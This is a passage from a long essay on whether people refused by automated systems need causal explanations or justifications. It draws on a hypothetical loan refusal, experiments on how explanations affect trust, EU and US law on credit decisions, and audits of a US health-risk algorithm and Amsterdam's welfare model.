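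A complete account would be too long for Ruth to use. Ameisen and colleagues' graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, even after trimming. According to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words. The bank's network refused 1,510 people in its trial. Trying to explain those refusals at three hours each would take 4,530 hours, and if the success rate were similar, about three quarters of the attempts would give no satisfying answer. Better software could reduce the hours, but a summary short enough for Ruth will always leave out most of what the network did.

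The only obstacle that more work may never remove is that two accounts of the causal path can both pass every test. When they do, there is no single path, and the bank should not claim to have found one. It can still report the result of any particular intervention, because that result doesn't depend on which account is right.

Much of the rest is work that nobody has done yet. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2025 that they did not understand how their models do most of what they do. It took them four months to start closing the gap in explaining attention, so an argument that treats the limits of March 2025 as permanent could soon be out of date. For now, Babic and colleagues are right that nobody can show a patient the full path from a scan to a diagnosis.

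Their position is weaker in Ruth's case. Her application is a table of fifty entries, and a bank can often get a readable model of similar accuracy for data like that. Her bank tried one, the six-rule scorecard, and rejected it because it turned away too many reliable borrowers. That is a respectable reason, but the explanation is missing because of the bank's own choice, and the bank should have to defend that choice along with the rest of its file.

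## What explanations and justifications do to the people who receive them

If Ruth's bank had chosen the six-rule scorecard, its staff could have traced every refusal from the application to the result. Defenders of interpretable models expect this to help people notice mistakes, while defenders of justification expect good reasons to help Ruth more than a list of weights would. Researchers have tested related expectations on doctors and on thousands of people recruited online, and some of the results challenge both views.

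### Trust and warranted trust

When a study reports that an explanation improved trust, it may mean only that people accepted or relied on the system's output more. Their trust is *warranted* to the extent that they rely on the output when it is right and not when it is wrong. Neither kind of trust is the same as being able to challenge a decision, since Ruth might be certain that the bank has made a mistake and still have no grounds to give in her complaint.

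Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 of the network's recommendations, of which 80 are right, and does the opposite whenever she disagrees. When the recommendations come without reasons, she accepts 70% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The bank then attaches a fluent paragraph of reasons to each recommendation, and she accepts 90% of both kinds.

| | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Her correct decisions |
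|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 56 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 68 |
| Fluent reasons | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 74 |

She now accepts 90 recommendations instead of 64, so her trust has risen. That trust is less warranted, because she accepts right and wrong recommendations at the same rate and catches 2 mistakes where she used to catch 12. She makes more correct decisions only because she now copies a network that is usually right. The paragraphs would therefore look like a success in a study that counted only correct decisions. If 60 of the 100 recommendations had been right, the same habits would have cut her correct decisions from 66 to 58. An experiment therefore has to include cases in which the system is wrong.

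### Readable models and unnoticed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some of them could see how the model calculated its price, and others saw only the price. Each model was a weighted sum, so people who saw the calculation had a complete and faithful account of it. For each of the apartments that mattered most to the comparison, everyone with a model saw the same predicted price.

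People who saw inside the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions. That is useful to somebody like Ruth, who wants to know what would get her the loan. But on ordinary apartments, they followed their model no more closely than people with the hidden eight-fact model followed theirs, although following it more would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced the apartment much too high. Participants who could see the calculation could have spotted this, yet their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of participants who couldn't see it. The result held up in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high.

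Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In another experiment, they showed some participants a note saying the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the calculation essentially disappeared. People who could see the calculation also corrected the model better when they had to estimate the price before seeing the model. A bank that adopts a readable scorecard could likewise have its loan officers write down their own view of an application before they see the score.

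Clinicians have more expertise than online workers, but explanations did not reliably protect them either. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023. They randomly assigned 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to use an AI model with or without explanations based on chest X-rays. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be causes. The researchers deliberately biased the model for some of the patients. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time, and the table shows how using the model changed that in percentage points.

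| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy lost to the biased model, a difference small enough to be chance. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial doesn't prove that explanations are useless. Even at the favourable end, they would have recovered only about two thirds of the lost accuracy. Jabbour accounts for the result by saying that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

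*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of medical imaging studies, reports a similar pattern among 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

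The same review rated only eight (15.7%) of the studies it covered as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, researchers randomly assigned 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations led to better understanding and more trust and satisfaction than LIME and another attribution method. The participants were not medical experts, and the fact that people like or trust an explanation does not show that it helps them catch a wrong diagnosis.

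### Trust from seeing results

People can also come to trust a system by watching how often it is right. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared the effect of such feedback with that of explanations in two online experiments with 1,511 people. Participants estimated how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date, and could revise their estimates after seeing the prediction of a model that was about 79% accurate. Some also saw a chart of the inputs that mattered, either to the model as a whole (made with SHAP) or to its prediction for that couple (made with LIME). Some learned the actual outcome after each couple.

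The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's prediction).

If a participant answers 40%, the model predicts 80%, and she changes her answer to 60%, the weight is 0.5. A final answer of 80% would give a weight of 1. Going past the model's prediction to 90% would give 1.25, and moving away from it to 30% would give −0.25.

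Learning the outcomes raised this weight by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts had smaller, unreliable effects and did not significantly improve people's accuracy in either experiment. Babic and colleagues cite this work to support their view that people can trust what they don't understand. It does support that view, but much of the added trust was not warranted. Knowing the outcomes clearly improved accuracy in only one experiment. It also increased how often people overshot the model's prediction (from 8% to 21% of answers) and how often they moved away from it (from 3% to 7%). People often went against the model after following it and seeing it do worse than their own first estimate.

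A bank would find this kind of feedback hard to provide, because it sees outcomes only for the loans it approves. Its loan officers would not learn from experience when they had rejected someone who would have repaid, which is the mistake Ruth worries about.

### Explanations from a language model

Readers have to work out for themselves what the numbers in a chart of inputs mean. A language model can write an argument in ordinary sentences, which is much closer to what a doctor would hear from a colleague. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested advice from GPT-4 with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone, and the other groups received the advice, including its mistakes, in one of three formats.

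| Format | GPT-4's main answer was right | Radiologists' gain over the control group | Wrong answers they followed when the explanation was wrong too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. The last column doesn't support that conclusion very well, because radiologists who read the full reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who got hardly any explanation.

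Better advice could account for part of the gain, since GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. In cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, which was not a statistically significant difference. That comparison leaves out the cases where the format changed the advice, so it could have missed a real benefit.

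The 80% figure for the ranked list is alarming, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one too early. But GPT-4 got only seven main answers wrong in that format, and four when it reasoned step by step, so the groups had to resist different mistakes. Seven cases are too few to show that lists mislead doctors in general. GPT-4 is also an old model by now.

The experiment didn't test whether the written steps matched how GPT-4 had reached its answer. A radiologist doesn't need them to match if the text mentions something she can check, such as a mass in the left kidney. The step-by-step text is therefore a fair test of the idea behind the proposal for a model that argues for its output, and the result is mildly encouraging for cases where the facts are visible on the screen.

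### Why a convincing argument can mislead

A good argument should increase a reader's confidence only if right answers are more likely than wrong ones to come with good arguments. The loan officer's network is right in 80 cases out of 100. If the bank's software can write a convincing paragraph for 95% of the right recommendations and 90% of the wrong ones, she will read 76 convincing paragraphs for right recommendations and 18 for wrong ones. A convincing paragraph should therefore raise her confidence in a recommendation only from 80% to about 81%.

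If the software could make a convincing case for only 30% of the wrong recommendations, she would read 6 of those instead of 18, and the chance would be 93%. The paragraphs could be equally well written at both banks, so she can't tell from them which bank she works for, and she may feel 93% sure when she should be 81% sure. This is how a persuasive justification raises trust while making it less warranted. The danger is greatest when a deployer can choose its reasons case by case, because it can usually find a respectable one for either decision.

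The paragraph may also give her less reason to look at the file herself. The apartment experiments suggest how this could happen, since people with more of the model to read missed the unusual number of bathrooms. A fluent argument similarly directs attention to the facts it mentions, and it may leave out the one that matters.

In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) distinguish four purposes that giving reasons serves in law. Giving reasons makes officials decide more carefully, helps people to appeal, respects both sides as people capable of reasoning, and strengthens the decision-maker's authority by making decisions easier to accept. But a network does not decide more carefully because somebody will ask for reasons, and automated explanations are often too poor to support an appeal. They conclude that explanations for the public serve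 only the last purpose well, so a right to explanation could sometimes do people more harm than good.

This is a legal argument that no experiment has tested, and it goes too far if it includes explanations that people can use. Telling Ruth that she would have got the loan with debts of 3 helps her to appeal if her debts really are 3. The argument is stronger against letters that aim to satisfy her. A bank that judged its letters by how many applicants stopped complaining would learn to write persuasive letters, whether or not its decisions were right.

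### Feeling that one understands

People judge explanations partly by whether they feel they understand, and that feeling can be wrong. Psychologists often show this by asking people to rate how well they understand a process, explain it step by step, and then rate their understanding again. If the second rating is lower, they have discovered that they understood less than they thought.

Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, argue that people have this illusion more strongly about human decisions than about algorithmic ones. Everyone has an intuitive sense of how they would make a decision, and they project it onto other people more readily than onto a computer. Ruth might think she knows how a loan officer assesses an application because she can imagine doing it, even though the officer's thinking could be as hidden from her as the network's weights.

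In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found the same kind of illusion in medicine, in experiments with 2,699 people. Participants overestimated how well they understood human medical decisions, which led them to believe they understood a doctor's decisions better than an algorithm's. The researchers think this helps explain why patients resist medical AI even where it performs better.

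These findings support Zerilli and colleagues' suspicion that people apply a double standard to machines, but they don't show whether we should ask less of the network or more of the loan officer. Bonezzi and colleagues warn that society may lose out if it demands more transparency from algorithms than from less accurate humans. Emma Young, writing for the British Psychological Society, replies that this depends on whether the algorithms really are more accurate. She adds that clear evidence of their accuracy in hiring, healthcare and punishment would do more to persuade a sceptical public.

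An explanation can create the illusion of understanding even if nobody reads it. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that people felt they understood an algorithm better when they merely believed they could look up an explanation. The belief made them feel more in control, and it could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good grounds. A bank could therefore gain trust by adding a link marked "How we made this decision" to its letters, even if few applicants clicked it. A link to its justification file might have the same effect, although the experiments were about explanations, not justifications.

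### What the people affected make of the reasons

Unlike a radiologist or a loan officer, Ruth doesn't choose whether to follow the network. Experiments on people in her position have mostly measured whether a decision seems fair to them.

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments in which people judged algorithmic decisions that came with different styles of explanation. The style affected their judgments mainly when the same person saw several styles. When people saw one style throughout, differences between the scenarios hid any effect it had. Ruth gets one letter and has nothing to compare it with, so experiments that show people several versions side by side may exaggerate how much the wording would matter to her.

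In an experiment with more than 160 online workers, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) compared four types of automatically generated explanation. People considered some types inherently less fair, while others could increase their confidence that the system was fair. A bank might therefore be able to improve its reputation for fairness by changing its explanations but not its decisions. Perceived fairness matters to a bank and its customers, but an auditor cannot use it to determine whether a refusal was discriminatory.

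Kolářová and Schmude expect justifications to help people both accept and contest decisions. They think people accept an unfavourable decision more easily if they agree with the institution's goals. Part of their evidence is a 2019 project in which Lee and colleagues worked with a community to design an algorithm for distributing donated food there. The people affected could choose which values the algorithm should prioritise, such as income, access to food or travel time, and they became more willing to accept decisions that sent a donation elsewhere. But this may have been because they had helped to set the rules, and Ruth would not get a say by reading about rules that her bank had already chosen.

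To keep justifications from becoming sales talk, Kolářová and Schmude propose that they include several points of view and invite opposition. They sketch an example for a system that an Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. One sheet lists arguments for and against the view that a wrong classification could harm people. Ruth's bank could similarly list the strongest reason for lending to her next to its reason for refusing. Kolářová and Schmude also want people to have a simple way to trigger a review, for instance if a system that is supposed to ignore race appears biased. But they don't want individuals to carry the whole burden, citing cookie notices, which many people click away without exercising their rights.

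Their paper sets out a position but doesn't test it. An earlier paper, Biran and McKeown's *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (2017), uses "justification" differently. It aims to help a person justify her own trust in a prediction. A doctor might need that kind of justification before acting on a forecast, but it doesn't settle whether a bank's grounds for refusing someone are acceptable.

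Qualitative research covers more of what people want to know. *Better Together?* (2024) used eight focus groups and twelve interviews to examine how people new to AI deliberate about a system when they can choose among explanations of its data, technical details, use and context. It also points out that research on explanations does not always include marginalised people, who are the most likely to suffer from bad decisions. An online worker judging an imaginary loan refusal has much less at stake than someone who needs the loan.

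None of these studies gave one group a causal explanation and another group a justification for the same decisions, then measured who could successfully challenge the wrong decisions. So the claim that people like Ruth are better off with a justification rests on philosophical argument and indirect evidence.

A direct test would have to plant different kinds of mistake. Researchers could ask volunteers to apply for a mock loan and refuse all of them. Some refusals would rest on a wrong debt figure, some on a postcode that the lender had promised to ignore, and some on a published policy that a reasonable person might reject. The rest would be correct. A causal explanation should help volunteers find the wrong figure and the forbidden postcode, because it identifies what caused the refusal. A justification should help them dispute the policy, but it could also conceal the use of the postcode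 by citing a true fact about their debts. If the researchers measured only how many volunteers accepted the result, a justification like that might score highest.

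## Deployed systems in court and under audit

Nobody has run that trial, but people have challenged real refusals, and courts have ruled on what a company must tell the people it refuses. Auditors have also examined deployed systems, sometimes without knowing how they worked internally.

### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal effects on a person or affect her about as seriously. The regulation's introduction gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person bring in a human, give her point of view and contest the decision.

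Article 15 of the GDPR lets people find out what data a company holds about them. For decisions that Article 22 covers, they can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences for them. The word "explanation" appears in neither article, but it does appear in recital 71, which is part of the law's introduction. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own, so lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR gave anyone a right to an explanation.

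The regulation also sets standards for the systems. Recital 71 calls for sound statistical methods, a low risk of error and safeguards against discrimination. Article 5 requires a company to be able to show that it handles data lawfully, fairly and accurately. This is a duty to justify, although the company would mostly have to justify itself to a regulator or a court.

### Who has to explain a credit score

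In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the EU considered a legal gap between two companies. SCHUFA, a German firm that sells credit scores, assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that she will behave as that group has.

A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her her data and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it kept the inputs and their weights secret. It said its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden.

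The German court asked whether producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender relies heavily on it. If it was not, SCHUFA would owe OQ no information about the logic behind her score because it had made no decision, and the lender could not give her that information because it didn't have it.

The Court of Justice held that the score is itself a decision when it plays a determining role in whether someone gets credit. According to the German court, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies.

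Ruth's bank could not escape its duties by buying scores from another company, because that company would then owe her the information. The same reasoning might apply to a bank whose loan officers almost always follow the network's recommendation, though the Court did not have to decide that.

The case also involved a German provision that allows companies to use a score only if the data behind it are demonstrably relevant to the prediction, according to a scientifically recognised statistical method. A company could show this with repayment records, which would justify using the score without tracing any computation. The provision also forbids scores based only on address data, but this is a weak protection against discrimination by postcode because a company can comply by adding one more input. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted whether the provision was compatible with Article 22.

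### What the explanation has to contain

The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with the content of the explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic. The company went to court, claiming that it had to protect a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It had told CK little except that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". When she tried to enforce the judgment, the city of Vienna found that the company had already done enough. She then challenged the city's decision in court.

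The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive

- her own data, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula behind the score
- the value that the formula assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different entries for a factor got the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. She had good reason to check it, because the information she had received suggested that her credit was very good, yet the assessment had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

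The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The company must make clear which of the person's data it used, and it can't excuse itself by pointing to the system's complexity. For a credit profile like CK's, the Court added, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

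### Whether the Court wants causes or reasons

The ruling mainly requires a causal explanation, though a modest one. The words "actually applied" rule out an account of a different procedure that would have led to the same refusal. Even if Dun & Bradstreet had given CK a good reason for refusing phone contracts to people who don't pay their bills, she would still not have known why the company had rated her credit as both very good and too poor. The Court said the company had to explain the difference if the two results did differ.

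The suggestion about different data calls for a counterfactual explanation, which a bank can give without following the steps inside the network. The full record of the multiplications behind Ruth's score would fail the Court's test, because no applicant could understand it. A bank can therefore accept Babic and colleagues' first premise, that nobody can recover the whole causal path, and still comply.

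Justification becomes relevant at the next stage, when a person contests the decision. The Court said that the main purpose of the information is to enable people to give their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly unless they understand the reasons for it. Once Ruth contests her refusal, she will want to know why her debts should count so heavily, and saying that the network responds to them does not answer that question. The ruling does not specify what a good answer would be.

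This fits Kolářová and Schmude's view that people need both a justification and a description of the system better than the view that a justification can replace the description. Babic and colleagues' claim is about what people ought to have, so this doesn't refute it, but a European deployer who followed their advice and sent only a justification would probably break the law.

### How a bank could comply

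With the toy network from the first section, Ruth's bank could answer her request as follows.

1. **List the entries it used:** an income of 4, debts of 6 and 1 for time in the job. Ruth can then correct any mistakes.
2. **Describe the procedure in plain words:** a network trained on past loans gives each applicant a score, and the bank refuses anyone who scores below 1.
3. **Report changes that it has tested:** she would have got the loan with debts of 3, an income of 6, or 3 for time in the job, if everything else had stayed the same.
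4. **Keep a copy of the network and of her application** exactly as they were on the day, so that a court can repeat the tests.

The Court did not require the fourth step, but Dun & Bradstreet's trouble in Vienna shows why a bank would want to take it. If a bank has retrained its network since refusing Ruth, it can no longer find out what would have changed her result.

A letter with only SHAP values would be riskier, because she could not work out from them how much lower her debt needed to be. LIME describes a second model, so a judge might also doubt that its explanation describes the procedure the bank actually applied. Neither ruling settles whether a letter based on either method would be sufficient.

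The recommended kind of letter could be truthful and still leave out the most important fact, for instance if the bank never tested the effect of Ruth's postcode. CK's expert wanted the list of other people's scores because one person's file shows so little.

The Court ruled that a company claiming that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. Ruth may therefore never see the network, but a judge can have an expert rerun her application with a different postcode.

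### The AI Act and the delayed rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains another right to an explanation. Under *Article 86* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a person can ask a deployer for clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include systems for credit scoring, hiring, education and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

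Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Its main use will therefore be in cases where a person makes the final decision with a system's help, which can fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. If a loan officer refuses Ruth a loan after reading the network's score, she would like to know whether the officer would have lent to her without it, which is a causal question about the system's role. A court will have to decide whether the "main elements of the decision" means the facts that made the difference, the grounds on which the bank relies, or both.

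It is hard to say when this right begins. Article 86 starts on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept that date but postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For systems in Annex III, those rules now start on 2 December 2027. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows the same difference in dates.

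The postponed part includes the rule that determines which systems count as high-risk, and the Omnibus does not settle whether Article 86 can apply before that rule does. A rejected applicant can argue that Article 86 is in force and that credit scoring is on the list. The bank can reply that no system on the list is legally high-risk before December 2027, so the article does not yet apply to any of them.

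Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, but private banks have no such deadline. Ruth's bank might avoid Article 86 for years by leaving its network as it is. Whether Article 86 protects its customers could therefore depend on whether routine retraining counts as a significant change in design.

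### Proposed changes to Article 22

The GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate law that would rewrite Article 22. Among other changes, a company could claim that an automated decision was necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Court relied on reading it as a prohibition in the SCHUFA case, where it said that the prohibition holds even if nobody invokes it.

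The governments of the member states seem to have resisted. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to national delegations on 20 February 2026, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the changes to the structure of Article 22 appear to have been removed. That negotiating draft changes nothing unless the Council and the European Parliament adopt a final law. The original proposal concerned when companies may automate decisions, so even if it passed, the Court's reading of Article 15 would still matter to anyone who received an automated decision.

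### Credit refusals in the United States

In the United States, Ruth would not have to ask what logic was involved. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, normally require a lender that refuses an application to notify the applicant within 30 days. The lender must either state its specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. Failing to meet the lender's internal standards or reach a qualifying score does not count as a specific reason.

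These reasons are causes of the decision, because the official commentary on Regulation B requires them to describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, including every principal one. A lender that marked an applicant down for the age of her car has to say so, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to defend the use of that factor in the notice, or even say how it counted against her, so a notice can fully meet the legal requirement to explain a decision without justifying it.

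The commentary was written for scorecards, which assign points for each factor. It describes two acceptable ways to find the principal reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed or among all applicants. An invented example shows that the two methods can produce different reasons.

| Factor | Ruth's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
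|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| Debts | 9 | 14 | 13 |

Compared with people who just passed, Ruth is 3 points short on income and 5 short on debts, so debts are the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 8 points short on income and 4 short on debts, so income is the main reason. The regulator has accepted both answers. SHAP's results also depend on the choice of baseline. A deep network makes the main reason even harder to identify because it doesn't assign separate points to each factor.

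In a circular of May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the regulator responsible for these rules, said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. In a footnote, the Bureau added that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, and that a lender using them must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. In a second circular, in September 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from its sample form if that wasn't the real one.

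This guidance has had doubtful standing since May 2025, when the bureau, under new leadership, withdrew 67 guidance documents and said it would issue guidance more sparingly. Lenders can no longer assume that the circulars describe what the bureau will enforce. But the circulars only interpreted a duty that the Act and Regulation B impose, and neither contains an exception for complex models. Applicants can also sue under the Act, so a lender that stopped giving accurate reasons would be taking a risk even if the bureau stopped enforcing the duty.

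### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

Credit notices and access requests help one person at a time. The best-known audit of a deployed system found a harm that no individual request would have revealed. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published the audit in *Science* in 2019 as *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*.

US hospitals and insurers use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra help, such as more nursing time and easier appointments. The audited algorithm gave each patient a risk score. Patients in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration, and the hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who could recommend them for the programme. The algorithm used data from insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but did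 not use race.

The auditors had data for 2013 to 2015 from a large teaching hospital, covering 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The data included each patient's score, the information used to calculate it, later costs and medical records. The auditors compared Black and White patients who had the same score.

The Black patients were considerably sicker. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for the White patients. Laboratory results and other measurements also showed this difference. For example, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure and diabetes than White patients with the same score.

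The auditors ran a simulation to see how many places in the programme this affected. They repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those the algorithm selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This happened because the developer had trained the algorithm to predict how much a patient would cost, as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less, partly because they received less care as a result of poverty and unequal treatment. Suppose two patients have the same four illnesses, but one costs $8,000 a year and the other, who sees a doctor less often, costs $6,200. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will still rank the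 first patient ahead, so greater accuracy would not have helped.

The auditors tested this by training new models on the same kind of data, each with a different target, and then looking at who was in the top 3%.

| What the model predicts | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% |
| Costs that better care could have avoided | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

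The auditors also contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. Black patients in that group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the developer and the auditors tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted costs, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

### What the auditors needed to know

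To detect the disparity, the auditors needed the algorithm's scores, the patients' race, and a measure of health that did not come from the algorithm. To find the cause of the disparity, they also needed to know what the algorithm predicted and to have enough data to train alternatives. They never had to follow a patient's data through the algorithm. Their investigation was causal, but it concerned a choice the designers had made, and the same method would work for a deep network.

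Most techniques for explaining single decisions would have missed the problem. Race was not an input, so nobody could have tested its effect by changing it in a patient's file and running the algorithm again. A list of the most important inputs would have consisted of diagnoses, medicines and past costs, which all sound sensible for a hospital to consider. A Black patient who asked for a counterfactual explanation might have learned that she would have got a place if her past care had cost more. That explanation would have been true and might have raised suspicion, but it would not have shown that the algorithm treated one group worse than another.

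A badly chosen justification would also have missed the bias. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Those with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, which the hospital could have recorded as evidence of fairness. The audit succeeded because the auditors asked whether costs were the right thing to predict. Loi and colleagues and Pamuk want deployers to answer that question in public.

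This is strong evidence for part of Babic and colleagues' case: people can show that a system is unjustified, and improve it, without knowing its internal steps. But they need an independent measure of what matters. The hospital had blood tests and diagnoses for patients the algorithm had passed over. A bank has no such record for applicants like Ruth unless it runs a trial in which it lends to everyone.

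The audit's measure is also open to argument, because a count of chronic conditions is another proxy for need and treats a mild condition like a serious one. The laboratory results were important because they made it unlikely that the gap came from the way the auditors had counted.

The audit also could not establish whether any particular patient had missed out because of the bias. It showed that the algorithm had favoured the wrong people overall, and the simulation replaced some of them with others, but a patient who wanted to challenge her own exclusion would have needed her score under a better target.

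### Amsterdam's readable welfare model

If a hidden causal path makes it hard to find unjustified systems, a readable model should make it easier to find them. Amsterdam tested this idea unusually thoroughly. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes the test, based on an investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

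The city wanted a better way to decide which welfare applications to investigate for mistakes or fraud. Its model, Smart Check, used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sensitive entries such as nationality, gender and age, as well as postcodes, which could act as proxies for them. They chose an explainable boosting machine, an additive model that gives every input its own curve, so that staff could see how much each entry added to a person's risk score.

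The city also did much of what defenders of public justification ask for. It consulted outside experts and presented its plans to the Participation Council, which represents people on benefits and their advocates. The council opposed the project because it feared discrimination and harm to applicants' rights, but the city went ahead after listening to its objections.

In early tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more and others for less. Afterwards, the difference in the tests largely disappeared, and the city began a pilot with real applications in 2023.

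In the pilot, bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. The city had hoped to investigate fewer people and to choose them better, but Smart Check flagged more applicants than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project, and caseworkers continued to make the decisions.

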